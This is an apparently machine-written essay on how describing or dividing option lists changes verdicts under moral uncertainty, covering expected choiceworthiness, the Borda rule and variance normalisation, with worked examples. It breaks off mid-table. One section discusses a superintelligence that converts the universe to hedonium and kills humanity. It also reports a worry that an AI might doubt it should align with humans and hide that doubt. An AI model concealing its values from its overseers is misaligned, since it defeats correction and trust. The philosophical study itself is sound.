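# How the description and division of options changes what is permissible under moral uncertainty

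## From uncertain moral theories to a set of permissible acts

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what morality requires, not about the facts. Someone can know exactly what £20 will buy and still not know whether she has to give it away. Many philosophers who study how such a person should act propose a rule that takes the moral theories she finds plausible, her degree of belief in each, and a list of the things she could do, and returns the acts that are permissible for her. Under many of these rules, the result also depends on how the list is drawn up. Listing one act as two, or several decisions as one, may change which acts are permissible even when the theories and her degrees of belief stay the same.

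In an example from *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord 2020), Alice has £20. She can spend it on a meal at a pleasant restaurant or on four insecticide-treated bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. She knows these facts but doesn't know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are.

### Theories, credences and options

A moral theory here is anything that evaluates the acts open to an agent. It can be a complete doctrine, such as a form of utilitarianism (roughly, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being), or a single disputed consideration, such as whether killing is morally the same as letting die. An agent's credence in a theory is her degree of belief, from 0 to 1, that it is true. Alice might have credence 0.6 in a theory on which the meal is fine and 0.4 in a theory on which she must buy the nets.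 Nobody supposes that people have such exact credences, and MacAskill and colleagues think their arguments would still hold with vaguer ones.

An option is an act open to the agent, as it appears on the list that the rule evaluates, called the option list or menu. MacAskill and colleagues ask that the options be mutually exclusive and jointly exhaustive, so that the agent takes exactly one of them. They otherwise let an option be an act, a plan of action, or anything else that someone can choose and morally assess, which leaves open what counts as one option.

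Choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons that a theory gives for an option. Some theories only rank options. If a theory ranks honesty above silence and silence above lying, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent it, but so do 100, 2 and 1, because only the order matters. Other theories also fix how large the gaps are relative to each other. Their numbers work like temperatures. The step from 20 to 30 degrees Celsius is twice the step from 20 to 25, and it is still twice as large in Fahrenheit. Multiplying all of such a theory's numbers by the same positive factor, or adding a constant to them all, doesn't change the theory. Many moral views seem to have no such numbers. Kantian ethics, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* points out, sorts acts into those that violate the Categorical Imperative and those that don't, and has no place for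 the claim that murder is ten times as wrong as lying.

The word "permissible" has two uses here. According to MacAskill and colleagues, an option is permissible on a single theory if no other option in the set is more choiceworthy on that theory. A rule for moral uncertainty also gives a set of permissible options, which are those it allows given all the theories and credences together. MacAskill and colleagues call these options "appropriate" to keep the two senses apart. An option can be permissible in the second sense even if it is impermissible on every theory. In one of their cases, a doctor, Susan, has credence 0.5 that chimpanzee welfare has no moral value and 0.5 that it has a great deal. Treatment A is permissible if chimpanzees don't matter and extremely wrong if they do. Treatment C is extremely wrong if they don't matter and permissible if they do. Treatment B is slightly wrong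 either way. MacAskill and colleagues think Susan should choose B, even though it is the only treatment she is certain is wrong.

Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden reject this project. They hold, with variations, that what a person ought to do depends on the true moral principles and her beliefs about the facts, not on her beliefs about moral principles. The usual reply is a case like Jane's, also from *Moral Uncertainty*. Jane would enjoy foie gras and vegetarian risotto equally. She thinks animal welfare probably doesn't matter, but she finds it plausible that it does. The risotto is better on one view she takes seriously and worse on none, so ordering the foie gras looks like a mistake, whichever view is true. Anyone who agrees accepts at least one norm for acting under moral uncertainty.

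### Expected choiceworthiness

The best-known rule, maximising expected choiceworthiness, treats moral uncertainty the way decision theory treats uncertainty about the weather. The agent multiplies each option's choiceworthiness on each theory by their credence in that theory and adds up the results, and the options with the highest total are permissible. *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (Gustafsson 2022) has a small case that illustrates the rule, with two theories, T1 and T2, and two options, Up and Down. The agent believes T1 slightly more than T2, and the credences of 0.55 and 0.45 used below are illustrative.

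| Option | Choiceworthiness on T1 (credence 0.55) | Choiceworthiness on T2 (credence 0.45) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 5 | 1 | 0.55 × 5 + 0.45 × 1 = 3.2 |
| Down | 4 | 4 | 0.55 × 4 + 0.45 × 4 = 4.0 |

Only Down is permissible. T1 is the likelier theory and favours Up, but only by one unit, whereas T2 favours Down by three. Up becomes permissible only when credence in T1 reaches 0.75.

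Two simpler rules use credences but not the size of the gaps. My Favourite Theory permits whatever the theory with the highest credence permits, and My Favourite Option permits the option most likely to be best. In this case, both permit only Up.

MacAskill and colleagues defend averaging with the example of a woman deciding whether to eat chicken. She is certain that eating a person is wrong but unsure whether a chicken is a person. She can't tell whether her doubt is factual (what chickens can experience) or moral (which experiences make something a person). If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, she might need to spend a lot of effort finding out which kind she has before deciding. That seems absurd, and since expected value is the standard treatment for factual doubt, they take it as the default for moral doubt too.

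They also raise an objection to My Favourite Theory that resembles the problem with options. Suppose someone has credence 0.4 in a theory that forbids killing one person to save ten and 0.6 in hedonistic utilitarianism, which requires it. Under My Favourite Theory, she should kill, because utilitarianism has her highest credence. She then learns that hedonistic utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions and gives each credence 0.3. The theory that forbids killing now has her highest credence, so she should refrain, although she is as confident as before that killing is right. Dividing theories differently is separate from dividing options differently, and a rule may handle one well and the other badly.

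### The missing common unit

Averaging works only if a unit on T1 is worth the same as a unit on T2, and it is hard to see what would make that true. If we multiply all of T1's numbers by ten, it is still the same theory, with the same order and the same relative gaps, but Up is now worth 50 on it and Down 40. The expected choiceworthiness of Up becomes 27.95 and that of Down 23.8, so the verdict changes from Down to Up. Any factor above about two and a half has the same effect.

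Gustafsson compares this to exchange rates between currencies: believing partly in two theories doesn't commit anyone to a particular rate. His example is total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's well-being, and average utilitarianism, which divides the sum by the number of people. If one unit of average well-being equals one unit of total well-being, the average view will count for almost nothing in most choices, and any other rate seems arbitrary.

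One partial answer works for theories that already share most of their content. Someone who is certain that well-being has value, and unsure only whether beauty does too, can naturally count a unit of well-being the same on both views. This does little for a utilitarian who is tempted by Kant. Normalisation rescales each theory's numbers to put the theories on an equal footing, for instance by giving each the same range or the same spread across options (variance normalisation). Another approach drops the numbers and treats theories as voters who rank the options. The Borda rule, for example, scores an option by how many others each theory ranks below and above it. Normalisation and voting both avoid the search for a natural exchange rate, but they make an option's standing depend on which other options the calculation includes.

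The choice of unit already matters in practice to people who program machines. *Accounting for Context* (2026) applies expected choiceworthiness to a robot that must choose between two rooms. On a utilitarian theory, the left room is worth 1 and the right room 0. On a deontological theory, which judges acts by duties and rules, the left room is worth 0 and the right room 3. Unusually, the credences vary with the room: 0.2 utilitarian and 0.8 deontological for the left, and 0.6 and 0.4 for the right. The left room therefore scores 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2, the right room scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, and the robot goes right. If the programmer had written the utilitarian values as 10 and 0, the left room would have scored 2 and the robot would have gone left.

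*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) avoids the need for a common unit across theories by giving strict priority to the theory that people believe more. In its example, the best plan is to steal insulin on a utilitarian theory and to wait on an absolutist theory. The method selects the more credible theory's best plan, however much is at stake on the other theory. When the two are equally credible, it needs another way to choose.

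### Bostrom's permissibility proposal

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2014) considers using a set of permissible acts to constrain machines that far surpass human intelligence. Bostrom asks what final goal to give such a machine when no ethical theory has majority support even among philosophers, and he suggests leaving part of the question to the machine. One candidate goal is to do what is morally right. A less demanding one is to pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition" through morally permissible actions only. Eliezer Yudkowsky coined that term for what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Bostrom adds that the machine should shut down in a controlled way if part of the instruction has no clear meaning, if its makers are radically confused about that meaning, if there are no objective moral truths, or if building a machine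 with this goal was itself impermissible.

This leaves plenty of freedom if the true moral theory consists of a few basic constraints, but there may be none if only the best available act is permissible. Bostrom considers hedonistic consequentialism, on which an act is permissible only if no other feasible act would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. A machine that knew this theory to be true might convert the accessible universe into "hedonium", matter arranged to generate as much pleasure as possible, and humanity would probably die as a result. Bostrom would prefer to set aside the Milky Way for humans and other animals, since a hundred billion galaxies would remain for pleasure. Under hedonistic consequentialism, setting it aside is wrong only because converting everything is also feasible.

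Bostrom thinks that wanting to keep the Milky Way as a preserve for humanity is compatible with giving morality great weight. Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, disagrees. He argues that the choice affects only the Milky Way, so what happens in other galaxies is irrelevant, just as the survival of seven billion other people doesn't excuse a murder. The preserve might mean 10^24 flourishing beings where there could have been 10^45 even happier ones. Häggström admits that he still shares Bostrom's preference. In *Superintelligence 24*, an online reading group's discussion of the chapter, one participant objected that the machine might remain morally uncertain even after long reflection, and that this was a reason to let humanity keep its galaxy.

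That objection points to a gap in the proposal, because Bostrom's illustration supposes that the machine knows which theory is true. If it instead has credence 0.6 in hedonistic consequentialism and 0.4 in a theory that forbids killing people, "Take only permissible actions" no longer settles what it may do. If it may do only what every theory permits, the set of permissible acts can be empty, as it would be for Susan. If it may do whatever some theory permits, a credence of 0.01 in hedonistic consequentialism is enough to permit ending humanity. Anything in between is a rule for moral uncertainty, and somebody has to choose it. The shutdown clause doesn't obviously help, because a machine can understand an instruction and still be uncertain between two theories. Bostrom does say, in discussing decision theory, that its details could matter when a machine faces fundamental normative uncertainty.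 He also says that a machine with the stronger goal of moral rightness should revert to extrapolated volition or shut down if it finds it sufficiently probable that there are no objective moral truths, but he gives no such threshold for a machine that is uncertain between moral theories.

The reading group ran into the same difficulty in a different way. One participant wanted morality only to restrict a machine's goals, through a near-absolute ban on doing harm. Another replied that every course of action harms someone. Running simulations to cure cancer uses electricity, and coal power kills about a hundred people per terawatt-hour, but not running them leaves cancer patients to die. The first participant answered that doing nothing is always allowed, since a machine that does nothing causes no harm. Moral theories disagree about whether that is so.

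More recent writers start from the uncertainty itself. Wei Dai (2025), in *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, worries that a philosophically competent AI would realize it shouldn't be highly certain that it ought to align with humans, and that training might teach it to hide this. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, argue for a parliamentary approach, a family of methods that give each theory influence in proportion to its credence and reach decisions somewhat as delegates would. *Maximum Entropy Morality Metaplastic Constitutionalism And The Dynamic Virtues* (2026) abandons the goal of a final morality and proposes a constitution that would keep moral inquiry going and guarantee existing beings a minimum of welfare. A machine under such a constitution would still have to choose among acts, and someone, perhaps the machine itself, would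 have to list them.

### Four changes to an option list

Alice's list has two entries, the meal and the nets. It can change in four ways that are easy to run together.

Splitting means listing one option as several without changing what the agent can do, and merging is the reverse. For example, Alice splits an option when she replaces "buy the nets" with "buy the nets by card" and "buy the nets in cash", both of which she could already do.

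Adding a near-duplicate, or clone, gives the agent a new act that every theory ranks right next to an option she already had. For example, a second charity opens and offers Alice almost the same nets at almost the same price.

Adding or removing an unrelated option, one that is not a near-copy of any other on the list, also changes what the agent can do. The option may be a serious rival or plainly bad, as when Alice notices that she could drop the £20 down a drain.

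Bundling joins separate choices into one. Alice will have £20 this week and £20 next week. Instead of choosing between the meal and the nets each week, she chooses once among four two-week plans: a meal both weeks, nets both weeks, a meal then nets, or nets then a meal.

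## Splitting one option into two

Splitting one option into two can change what My Favourite Option, the Borda rule and variance normalisation permit, even though it looks like the most harmless of these changes because the agent can do exactly what she could do before. Adding a copy of an option can make the original impermissible, and under the Borda rule it can also make an impermissible original permissible.

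### Copies that compete for first place

Suppose Alice has credence 0.6 in theories that favour the nets and 0.4 in theories that favour the meal. My Favourite Option permits whichever option is most likely to be best, so it permits only the nets. She then notices that "buy the nets" covers two acts, ordering from a local factory and ordering from an importer, at the same price and with the same delivery date. Among the theories that favour the nets, those with a combined credence of 0.31 slightly favour the local factory, perhaps because the wages stay in the region. The others, with a combined credence of 0.29, slightly favour the importer.

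| Option | Credence that it is best, two options | Credence that it is best, three options |
|---|---|---|
| Meal | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Nets | 0.60 | |
| Nets from the local factory | | 0.31 |
| Nets from the importer | | 0.29 |

The meal now wins, even though Alice is still 60% confident that it is the worst option on her list. The only change is that she described one of her options in more detail.

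This happens because My Favourite Option counts only first places. Every theory that favours nets ranks both versions above the meal, but only one version can come first. A trivial difference between the two suppliers therefore has the same effect as a large one, provided the theories disagree about which supplier is better. If all the theories that favour nets preferred the factory, it would keep the full 0.60 and win. Nets stay permissible as long as the less popular version attracts less than 0.20.

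Exact duplicates are harmless here, provided that the rule gives each tied option a theory's full credence. Suppose Alice can pay for the nets "by card" or "in cash", and every theory ranks the two equally. MacAskill and colleagues word the rule so that it permits an option if it is "the option, or one of the options" most likely to be permissible. A theory that favours the nets makes both versions permissible, so each has 0.60 against the meal's 0.40. The meal would win if only a uniquely best option counted, because card and cash would each have 0, or if a theory's credence were divided among its tied options, because they would each have 0.30.

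My Favourite Theory doesn't have this problem. It depends only on which option a single theory ranks highest, and if that option is split, at least one of its versions will still be at the top. It is instead vulnerable to splitting theories, as the two versions of hedonistic utilitarianism showed. My Favourite Option adds up the credence behind each option, so splitting a theory doesn't affect it, but splitting an option can reverse its verdict.

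### Clone independence

Elections have the same difficulty, with candidates in place of options and voters in place of theories. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) opens with the 1934 election for governor of Oregon. Peter Zimmerman narrowly lost the Republican primary to Joe Dunne and then ran as an independent. Charles Martin, the Democrat, won with 116,677 votes to Zimmerman's 95,519 and Dunne's 86,923, although the two Republicans together took nearly 60% of the vote.

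In *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, Tideman (1987) recalls that when he was 12, he was up for class treasurer against a girl named Michelle, so he nominated her best friend, Charlotte. He won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11.

Tideman's definition of clones carries over directly to moral theories. A group of two or more options, but not the whole list, is a set of clones if no theory ranks an outside option between two of them or level with any of them. A rule is independent of clones if it meets two conditions whenever there are clones on the list:

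- A clone wins if and only if some clone from the same set still wins after one member of the set has gone.
- An option outside the set wins if and only if it still wins after any one of the clones has gone.

My Favourite Option fails both. When Alice's list includes both suppliers, the meal wins and neither version of the nets does. If she removes the importer, the nets from the factory win and the meal loses.

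Tideman's paper also has a parallel to the harmlessness of exact duplicates. Under approval voting, each voter may vote for as many candidates as they like. Tideman calls candidates "perfect clones" if every voter would rank them equally. Anyone who approves of one will approve of the others, so it doesn't matter how many are standing. Approval voting can still go wrong with ordinary clones, because people may vote only for their first choice, as his classmates did.

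Few voting rules satisfy clone independence. Of the 13 that Tideman examined, only two did: the alternative vote, which eliminates the last-placed candidate in each round and transfers their votes, and a rule that declares a tie whenever majority preferences form a cycle among the top candidates. The condition also does not cover imperfect clones, because two otherwise identical versions of an option stop counting as clones if even one theory ranks another option between them. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026) tests the rules that satisfy Tideman's condition on pairs that are almost clones, and finds that with four or more candidates none of them remains independent, however small the permitted departure from exact clones.

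Berker and colleagues observe that clones are easier to produce when candidates are more abstract. Anyone voting on drafts of a text can submit a lightly edited copy, and a developer whose AI model is in a public ranking can enter a second version with slightly different training. Options in a moral decision are even easier to clone, since describing one in more detail may be enough.

### How the Borda rule counts

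MacAskill and colleagues object to My Favourite Option for the same reason that many voting theorists object to rules that count only first places. Their example is a judge, Julia, who is very confident that a defendant is innocent but knows that if she acquits him, a crowd outside will riot and kill several people. She can convict, order a retrial or acquit. She has credence 0.35 in a theory that ranks conviction first, retrial second and acquittal last, 0.34 in one that ranks retrial first, acquittal second and conviction last, and 0.31 in one that ranks acquittal first, retrial second and conviction last. My Favourite Option permits only conviction, but Julia is certain that a retrial is at least second best and has nearly two-thirds credence that conviction is worst.

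The Borda rule, which MacAskill and colleagues recommend for theories that only rank options, uses the whole ranking. An option's Borda score on a theory is the number of options the theory ranks below it minus the number it ranks above it. For each option, Julia multiplies its score on each theory by her credence in that theory and adds the results. The option with the highest total is permissible. With credences expressed as percentages, a retrial scores 68, acquittal −8 and conviction −60.

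Subtracting the number of options above matters when a theory has ties. It makes every theory's scores add up to zero, so theories with ties have the same total score as theories without them.

### The trolley with two switches

Graham Oddie put this case to MacAskill, who discusses it in his doctoral thesis and in the book. A runaway train is heading for five people working on the track. Sophie is watching and has three options. She can do nothing, flick a switch to divert the train onto another track, where it will kill one person, or push a large man in front of the train, which will kill him and stop it. She has credence in three theories.

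| Theory | Credence | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 40% | Flick, then push, then do nothing |
| Simple Kantianism | 30% | Do nothing, then flick and push level |
| Sophisticated Kantianism | 30% | Do nothing, then flick, then push |

Doing nothing has two options below it on both Kantian theories and two above it on utilitarianism, so it scores 30 × 2 + 30 × 2 − 40 × 2 = 40. Flicking the switch has two options below it on utilitarianism, one above it on simple Kantianism, and one above and one below it on sophisticated Kantianism, so it scores 40 × 2 − 30 × 1 + 0 = 50. Pushing scores −90, so Sophie should flick the switch, which has the highest score.

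Now suppose Sophie can flick the switch to the left or to the right, and every theory ranks the two equally. Doing nothing has three options below it on the Kantian theories and three above it on utilitarianism, so its score rises to 60 × 3 − 40 × 3 = 60. Each way of flicking the switch still scores 50, and pushing falls to −160. On these scores, Sophie should do nothing and let five people die, only because the switch moves both ways. MacAskill and colleagues call this result bizarre. In *Normative Uncertainty*, MacAskill (2014) wrote that the objection would be "devastating" if it succeeded. His answer in both works is to give each option a size, which is divided among its versions when the option is split.

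An option's Borda score also equals the sum of its margins against the other options. Each margin is the credence that the option is better minus the credence that it is worse. Doing nothing beats flicking the switch by 60 to 40, a margin of 20, and beats pushing by the same margin. Flicking beats pushing by 70 to 0, since simple Kantianism ranks them equally. So doing nothing scores 20 + 20 = 40, and flicking scores −20 + 70 = 50.

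When flicking the switch is split into a left and a right version, doing nothing beats each of them by 20, so that margin counts twice. The left and right versions draw with each other, so neither gains from that comparison. Each further way of flicking the switch would add another 20 to the score for doing nothing. In general, adding an exact duplicate of an option counts every other option's margin against it a second time, whether that margin is positive or negative. An option that beats all the others head to head, like Julia's retrial, therefore can't lose by being split. Flicking the switch can, because it loses to doing nothing head to head and came out ahead only because it beat the push by a large margin.

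The same arithmetic applies if we split the other options. Sophie might do nothing by standing still or by walking away, and she might push the man from the left or from the right.

| Which options the list contains twice | Do nothing | Flick | Push | Permissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 50 | −90 | Flick |
| Flick | 60 | 50 each | −160 | Do nothing |
| Do nothing | 40 each | 30 | −110 | Do nothing |
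| Push | 60 | 120 | −90 each | Flick |
| All three | 80 each | 100 each | −180 each | Flick |

Splitting either of the two leading options produces the same reversal. Splitting the push more than doubles the score for flicking the switch, although Sophie's theories favour it no more than before. Doubling every option doubles every score and does not change their order. The Borda verdict therefore depends on what share of the options each kind of act makes up, and an agent who describes some kinds of act more finely than others changes those shares without meaning to.

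### Near-duplicates under the Borda rule

The two ways of flicking the switch aren't clones in Tideman's sense, because simple Kantianism ranks them equal to pushing, an option outside the pair. The rule still fails his condition. Suppose Sophie has credence 65% in sophisticated Kantianism, 35% in utilitarianism and none in simple Kantianism. With one way of flicking the switch, flicking wins by 70 to 60. With two, which are now true clones, doing nothing wins by 90 to 70.

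Tideman's own example has 48 voters and five candidates, including two pairs of clones. Candidate *y* wins, but if *w* withdraws, *x* wins instead. Neither *w* nor its clone *v* is close to winning, and neither is a clone of *x* or *y*.

In both of these examples, an option does worse because it has a copy or competes with one. The better-known complaint about the Borda rule is that adding copies of an option helps it. Alice's original credences were 0.6 in a theory that ranks the meal above the nets and 0.4 in a theory that ranks them the other way round, so the meal scores 20 and the nets −20. Now suppose there is also a slightly worse way to buy the nets, perhaps with a small delivery charge, which both theories rank just below the ordinary way.

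| Option | On the first theory (60%) | On the second theory (40%) | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meal | 2 below, 0 above | 0 below, 2 above | 40 |
| Nets | 1 below, 1 above | 2 below, 0 above | 80 |
| Nets with a delivery charge | 0 below, 2 above | 1 below, 1 above | −120 |

Alice should now buy the nets, although the only change is the addition of a worse way to buy them, which she would never choose. If the copy had been exact, the meal would still have won, by 40 to −20. But every theory ranks the ordinary nets above the worse version, so they gain 100 points, while the meal gains only its usual margin of 20. The nets' gain depends on this agreement among the theories, which under My Favourite Option would have made the copy harmless.

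Dummett (1998), in *The Borda count and agenda manipulation*, doubts that voters will often exploit this deliberately, but thinks it exposes a real defect. The Borda rule treats the step from each option to the next as the same size on every ranking, and in his view this penalises options for being unlike the others. On the second theory, the gap between the nets and the meal doubles when the option with the delivery charge is ranked between them, though the theory's reasons for preferring the nets are no stronger. According to Tideman, Borda originally defended the rule by arguing that each candidate ranked below a given one should add equally to the estimate of its merit. That makes some sense when the candidates are varied, but less when one is a near-copy of the winner, because the winner then gains a point for beating an option that differs from it only by a delivery charge.

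Dummett tries two ways of adjusting the size of the steps according to how different the options are. They often undo the effect but not always, and he isn't sure that a voting rule should undo it completely. His doubt is much more plausible when the near-copy is a new candidate who brings in new information about voters' preferences than when an agent has only described her old options more finely, which adds no new information.

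### Variance normalisation and equal say

If the theories fix the relative sizes of the gaps between options, a rule can do better than counting ranks, but it has to put the theories' numbers on a common scale. Variance normalisation does this by giving every theory the same variance, which is the average squared distance of its numbers from their mean. The agent subtracts the mean from each of a theory's numbers and divides by the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. The agent then maximises expected choiceworthiness using these rescaled numbers, which statisticians call z-scores.

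Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord defend the method in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. Their guiding idea is that theories in which the agent has equal credence should have "equal say", or equal influence on her decisions. They give two arguments that equal say means equal variance.

One argument for equalizing variance is geometrical. With two options, A and B, each theory can be plotted as a point, with its number for A on one axis and its number for B on the other. Theories that give A and B the same number lie on the diagonal and never affect what the agent should do, so distance from the diagonal is a natural measure of a theory's influence. A theory that gives A −4 and B 1 lies five times as far from it as a theory that gives A 3 and B 4. Giving theories equal influence means moving them all to the same distance.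 With more options, the plot has more dimensions, but a theory's distance from the line of completely indifferent theories is still proportional to the standard deviation of its numbers, so equal distance means equal variance.

The other argument uses the idea of voting power, the chance that one person's vote will be decisive. Suppose the agent has no idea how her credence will be divided among theories. Giving one theory slightly more credence will sometimes change her decision, and when it does, the change is an improvement according to that theory. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord take equal say to mean that the expected improvement is the same whichever theory receives the extra credence, and they prove that only variance normalisation meets this condition.

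Both arguments depend on choices that a sceptic could make differently. If distance is the sum of the absolute differences, the geometrical argument supports equalising the average distance from the median. If distance is the largest single difference, it supports equalising the range. If voting power is only the chance of being decisive, regardless of how much is at stake, the voting-power argument supports equalising the average gap between pairs of options. The authors prefer variance partly because it is the only method that both arguments support.

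The geometrical argument also gives each listed option one dimension and treats all dimensions alike, an assumption MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Splitting an option in two adds a dimension, and each theory's number for that option then counts twice towards that theory's distance.

### Four options become five

MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the effect with two theories that start with the same variance.

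| Option | T1 | T2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 10 |
| B | 16 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 22 |

T1 and T2 each have a mean of 10 and a variance of 54 across the options. Suppose D is split into two versions with no morally relevant difference between them. The mean of T1 falls to 8 and its variance rises to 59.2, while the mean of T2 rises to 12.4 and its variance rises to 66.2. To equalise the variances again, the agent has to compress T2 more than T1, so T2 has less influence than before.

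They stop after showing that the variances change, but the split can also change the verdict. A is better than B and C on both theories, so only A and D can win. A is 18 units better than D on T1, and D is 12 units better than A on T2. Before the split, the variances are equal, and A wins if the credence in T1 is above 12 ÷ (12 + 18), or 40%. After the split, the agent divides 18 by 7.69, the new standard deviation of T1, and 12 by 8.14, the new standard deviation of T2. The gaps become 2.34 and 1.47, and the threshold falls to about 38.7%.

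Listing D twice therefore changes what someone with credence 39% in T1 should choose. With the original list, the rescaled scores are 0.465 for D and 0.425 for A, so she should choose D. With D on the list twice, each version of D scores 0.314 and A scores 0.327, so she should choose A, even though T2 is the more likely theory and favours D.

Splitting an option raises a theory's variance if the option lies unusually far from the theory's mean and lowers it if the option lies close to the mean. The verdict depends on how the theories compare, and the theory on which the copied option is the greater outlier loses influence. D is 12 units from the mean on T2 and 10 on T1, so splitting D reduces T2's influence relative to T1's. Splitting each of the other options in turn gives the following results.

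| Option listed twice | Variance of T1 | Variance of T2 | Credence in T1 above which A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0 | 54.0 | 40.0% |
| A | 53.4 | 43.2 | 42.6% |
| B | 49.0 | 49.0 | 40.0% |
| C | 45.8 | 49.0 | 39.2% |
| D | 59.2 | 66.2 | 38.7% |

Splitting A or D hurts the option that is split. B is 6 units from the mean on both theories, so listing it twice makes no difference. C can't win at any credences, but listing it twice still shifts the threshold between A and D. Listing it three times lowers the threshold to 38.7%, which reverses the verdict for someone with a credence of 39%.

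These shifts are modest. Adding versions of D never lowers the threshold below about 37%, and adding versions of A never raises it above about 49.6%. An agent who is 70% confident in T1 can copy any one of these options any number of times without changing the verdict. The effect matters for agents whose credences are already near the threshold, and they can't tell from the theories alone which list of options is right.

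Range normalisation, which gives every theory the same distance between its best and worst options, is unaffected by exact duplicates. T1 runs from 0 to 18 and T2 from 4 to 22, so each has a range of 18, and copying an option changes neither range. The threshold stays at 40% for every list in the table. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord still reject range normalisation because it gives too much influence to theories that sort nearly all acts into two classes. It is also sensitive to added options that are not copies. An option that is worse than all the others on a theory widens that theory's range, even if nobody would ever choose it.

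## Adding or removing an option that should not matter

Adding a merely bad option can change the verdict of range normalisation and of some other rules. Removing an option that a rule has already rejected can also change its verdict. Unlike splitting an option, these changes alter what the agent can do, so a new verdict isn't automatically a mistake. Philosophers disagree about when it is one.

### Two conditions with one name

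In another case from MacAskill and colleagues, Jason, a manager at a sales company, has three applicants for one job. A is a single mother with no other work options. B is a recent graduate from a privileged background with a strong CV. C is a young black man from a poor background who has other work options. Jason isn't sure which of these facts matter morally.

| View | Credence | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
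| Virtue theory (hiring A is the compassionate thing to do) | 30% | A, B, C |
| Non-consequentialism (hire on qualifications alone) | 30% | B, C, A |
| Consequentialism (benefit society most) | 40% | C, A, B |

Under the Borda rule, C scores 40 × 2 + 30 × 0 − 30 × 2 = 20, A scores 0 and B scores −20, so Jason should hire C. MacAskill and colleagues think this is obviously right. The three rankings are rotations of one another, so the applicants' scores differ only because the credences do, and C comes first in the most likely ranking.

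Now suppose that A withdraws. B is better than C on two views with a combined credence of 60%, and C is better than B on the remaining 40%. B scores 20 and C scores −20, so Jason should now hire B instead of C, even though he wasn't going to hire A.

C's original score of 20 was the sum of its margins of 40 over A and −20 against B. B's score of −20 was the sum of its margins of 20 over C and −40 against A. Removing A leaves only the margins between B and C, where B was already ahead, so B now scores higher than C.

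The Borda rule therefore violates contraction consistency, the condition that removing impermissible options does not change which options are permissible. Writers on bargaining call this kind of condition "independence of irrelevant alternatives", but the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem uses that name for a different condition. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* states it, Arrow's condition requires the collective ranking of two options to depend only on how each individual ranks those two. It concerns changes in individuals' rankings of a fixed list of options, whereas contraction consistency concerns removing options from the list while the rankings stay the same.

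Jason's case can also show a violation of Arrow's condition. Suppose nobody withdraws, but Jason learns that hiring A would benefit society less than he thought, so consequentialism now ranks the applicants C, B, A. All three views still rank B and C in the same order as before, but the scores are now 60 for B, 20 for C and −80 for A, and the job goes to B. The encyclopedia has an example with 15 voters and four options in which one voter reorders her ranking but keeps *x* above *z*, and the Borda winner changes from *z* to *x*.

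A rule can satisfy contraction consistency but violate Arrow's condition. Suppose Jason calculates the scores once, with all three applicants on the list, and keeps them if anyone drops out. When A withdraws, C still has 20 and B still has −20, so he hires C, as contraction consistency requires. But news about A's benefit to society would change the scores, which Arrow's condition forbids.

MacAskill says that Arrow seems to have confused the two conditions, using one in his proof and defending it with an argument for the other. He finds contraction consistency more plausible, because Arrow's condition rules out the Borda rule "almost by fiat". Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, also thinks Arrow's condition is too strict. It usefully prevents spoilers, candidates who change the winner by taking support from someone similar, but it also prevents a rule from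 responding to how strongly people prefer one option to another. Maskin's weaker version lets the comparison of two options depend on how many others each person ranks between them, and together with several other conditions it singles out the Borda rule. In Jason's case, consequentialism ranked A between C and B before the news and nothing between them afterwards, so Maskin's condition allows the change.

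That defence works much better against Arrow's condition than against contraction consistency. When A withdraws, Jason learns nothing about how much better C is than B on any view. The number of applicants between them changes only because the list is shorter.

### Majorities that go in a circle

Replacing the Borda rule with another voting rule wouldn't solve Jason's problem. His credences favour A over B by 70 to 30, B over C by 60 to 40, and C over A by 70 to 30. Suppose a rule follows the greater credence when there are only two options. If it picks A from all three, it will switch to C when B is removed. Likewise, it will switch from B to A when C is removed, and from C to B when A is removed. If it permits two of the three, removing the third will leave only one of them permissible. The rule can satisfy contraction consistency only by permitting all three, which gives Jason no guidance.

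MacAskill appeals to a version of Arrow's theorem. If theories only rank options and can't be compared with one another, no rule can satisfy contraction consistency while also handling every possible combination of rankings, following the theories when they all agree, and preventing any single theory from always deciding. MacAskill regards the last three conditions as essential, and notes that every voting system voting theorists endorse violates contraction consistency. The objection can therefore only count against using voting rules at all, not in favour of replacing Borda with another one.

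My Favourite Theory avoids this problem by following only one theory, at least if that theory's own ranking doesn't depend on which options are available. Maximising expected choiceworthiness avoids it when the theories share a unit, because each option's total then depends only on its own choiceworthiness under each theory and the credences in those theories. The problem returns when the theories have no common unit and a rule uses the list of options to construct one.

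### A grant application that nobody would fund

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, describe Abdullah, who runs a philanthropic grant programme and has four applications. The first, a1, proposes unconditional cash transfers to poor communities, and a2 proposes leaflets promoting veganism. Application a3 proposes a local attempt to eradicate an infectious disease that mostly affects humans but also harms some animals. Application a4 proposes injecting rats with one randomly selected chemical after another for migraine research. Abdullah divides his credence between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans.

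| Application | All-species utilitarianism | Humans-only utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|
| a1, cash transfers | 10 | 10 |
| a2, vegan leaflets | 20 | 0 |
| a3, disease eradication | 15 | 9 |
| a4, migraine research | −50 | 0 |

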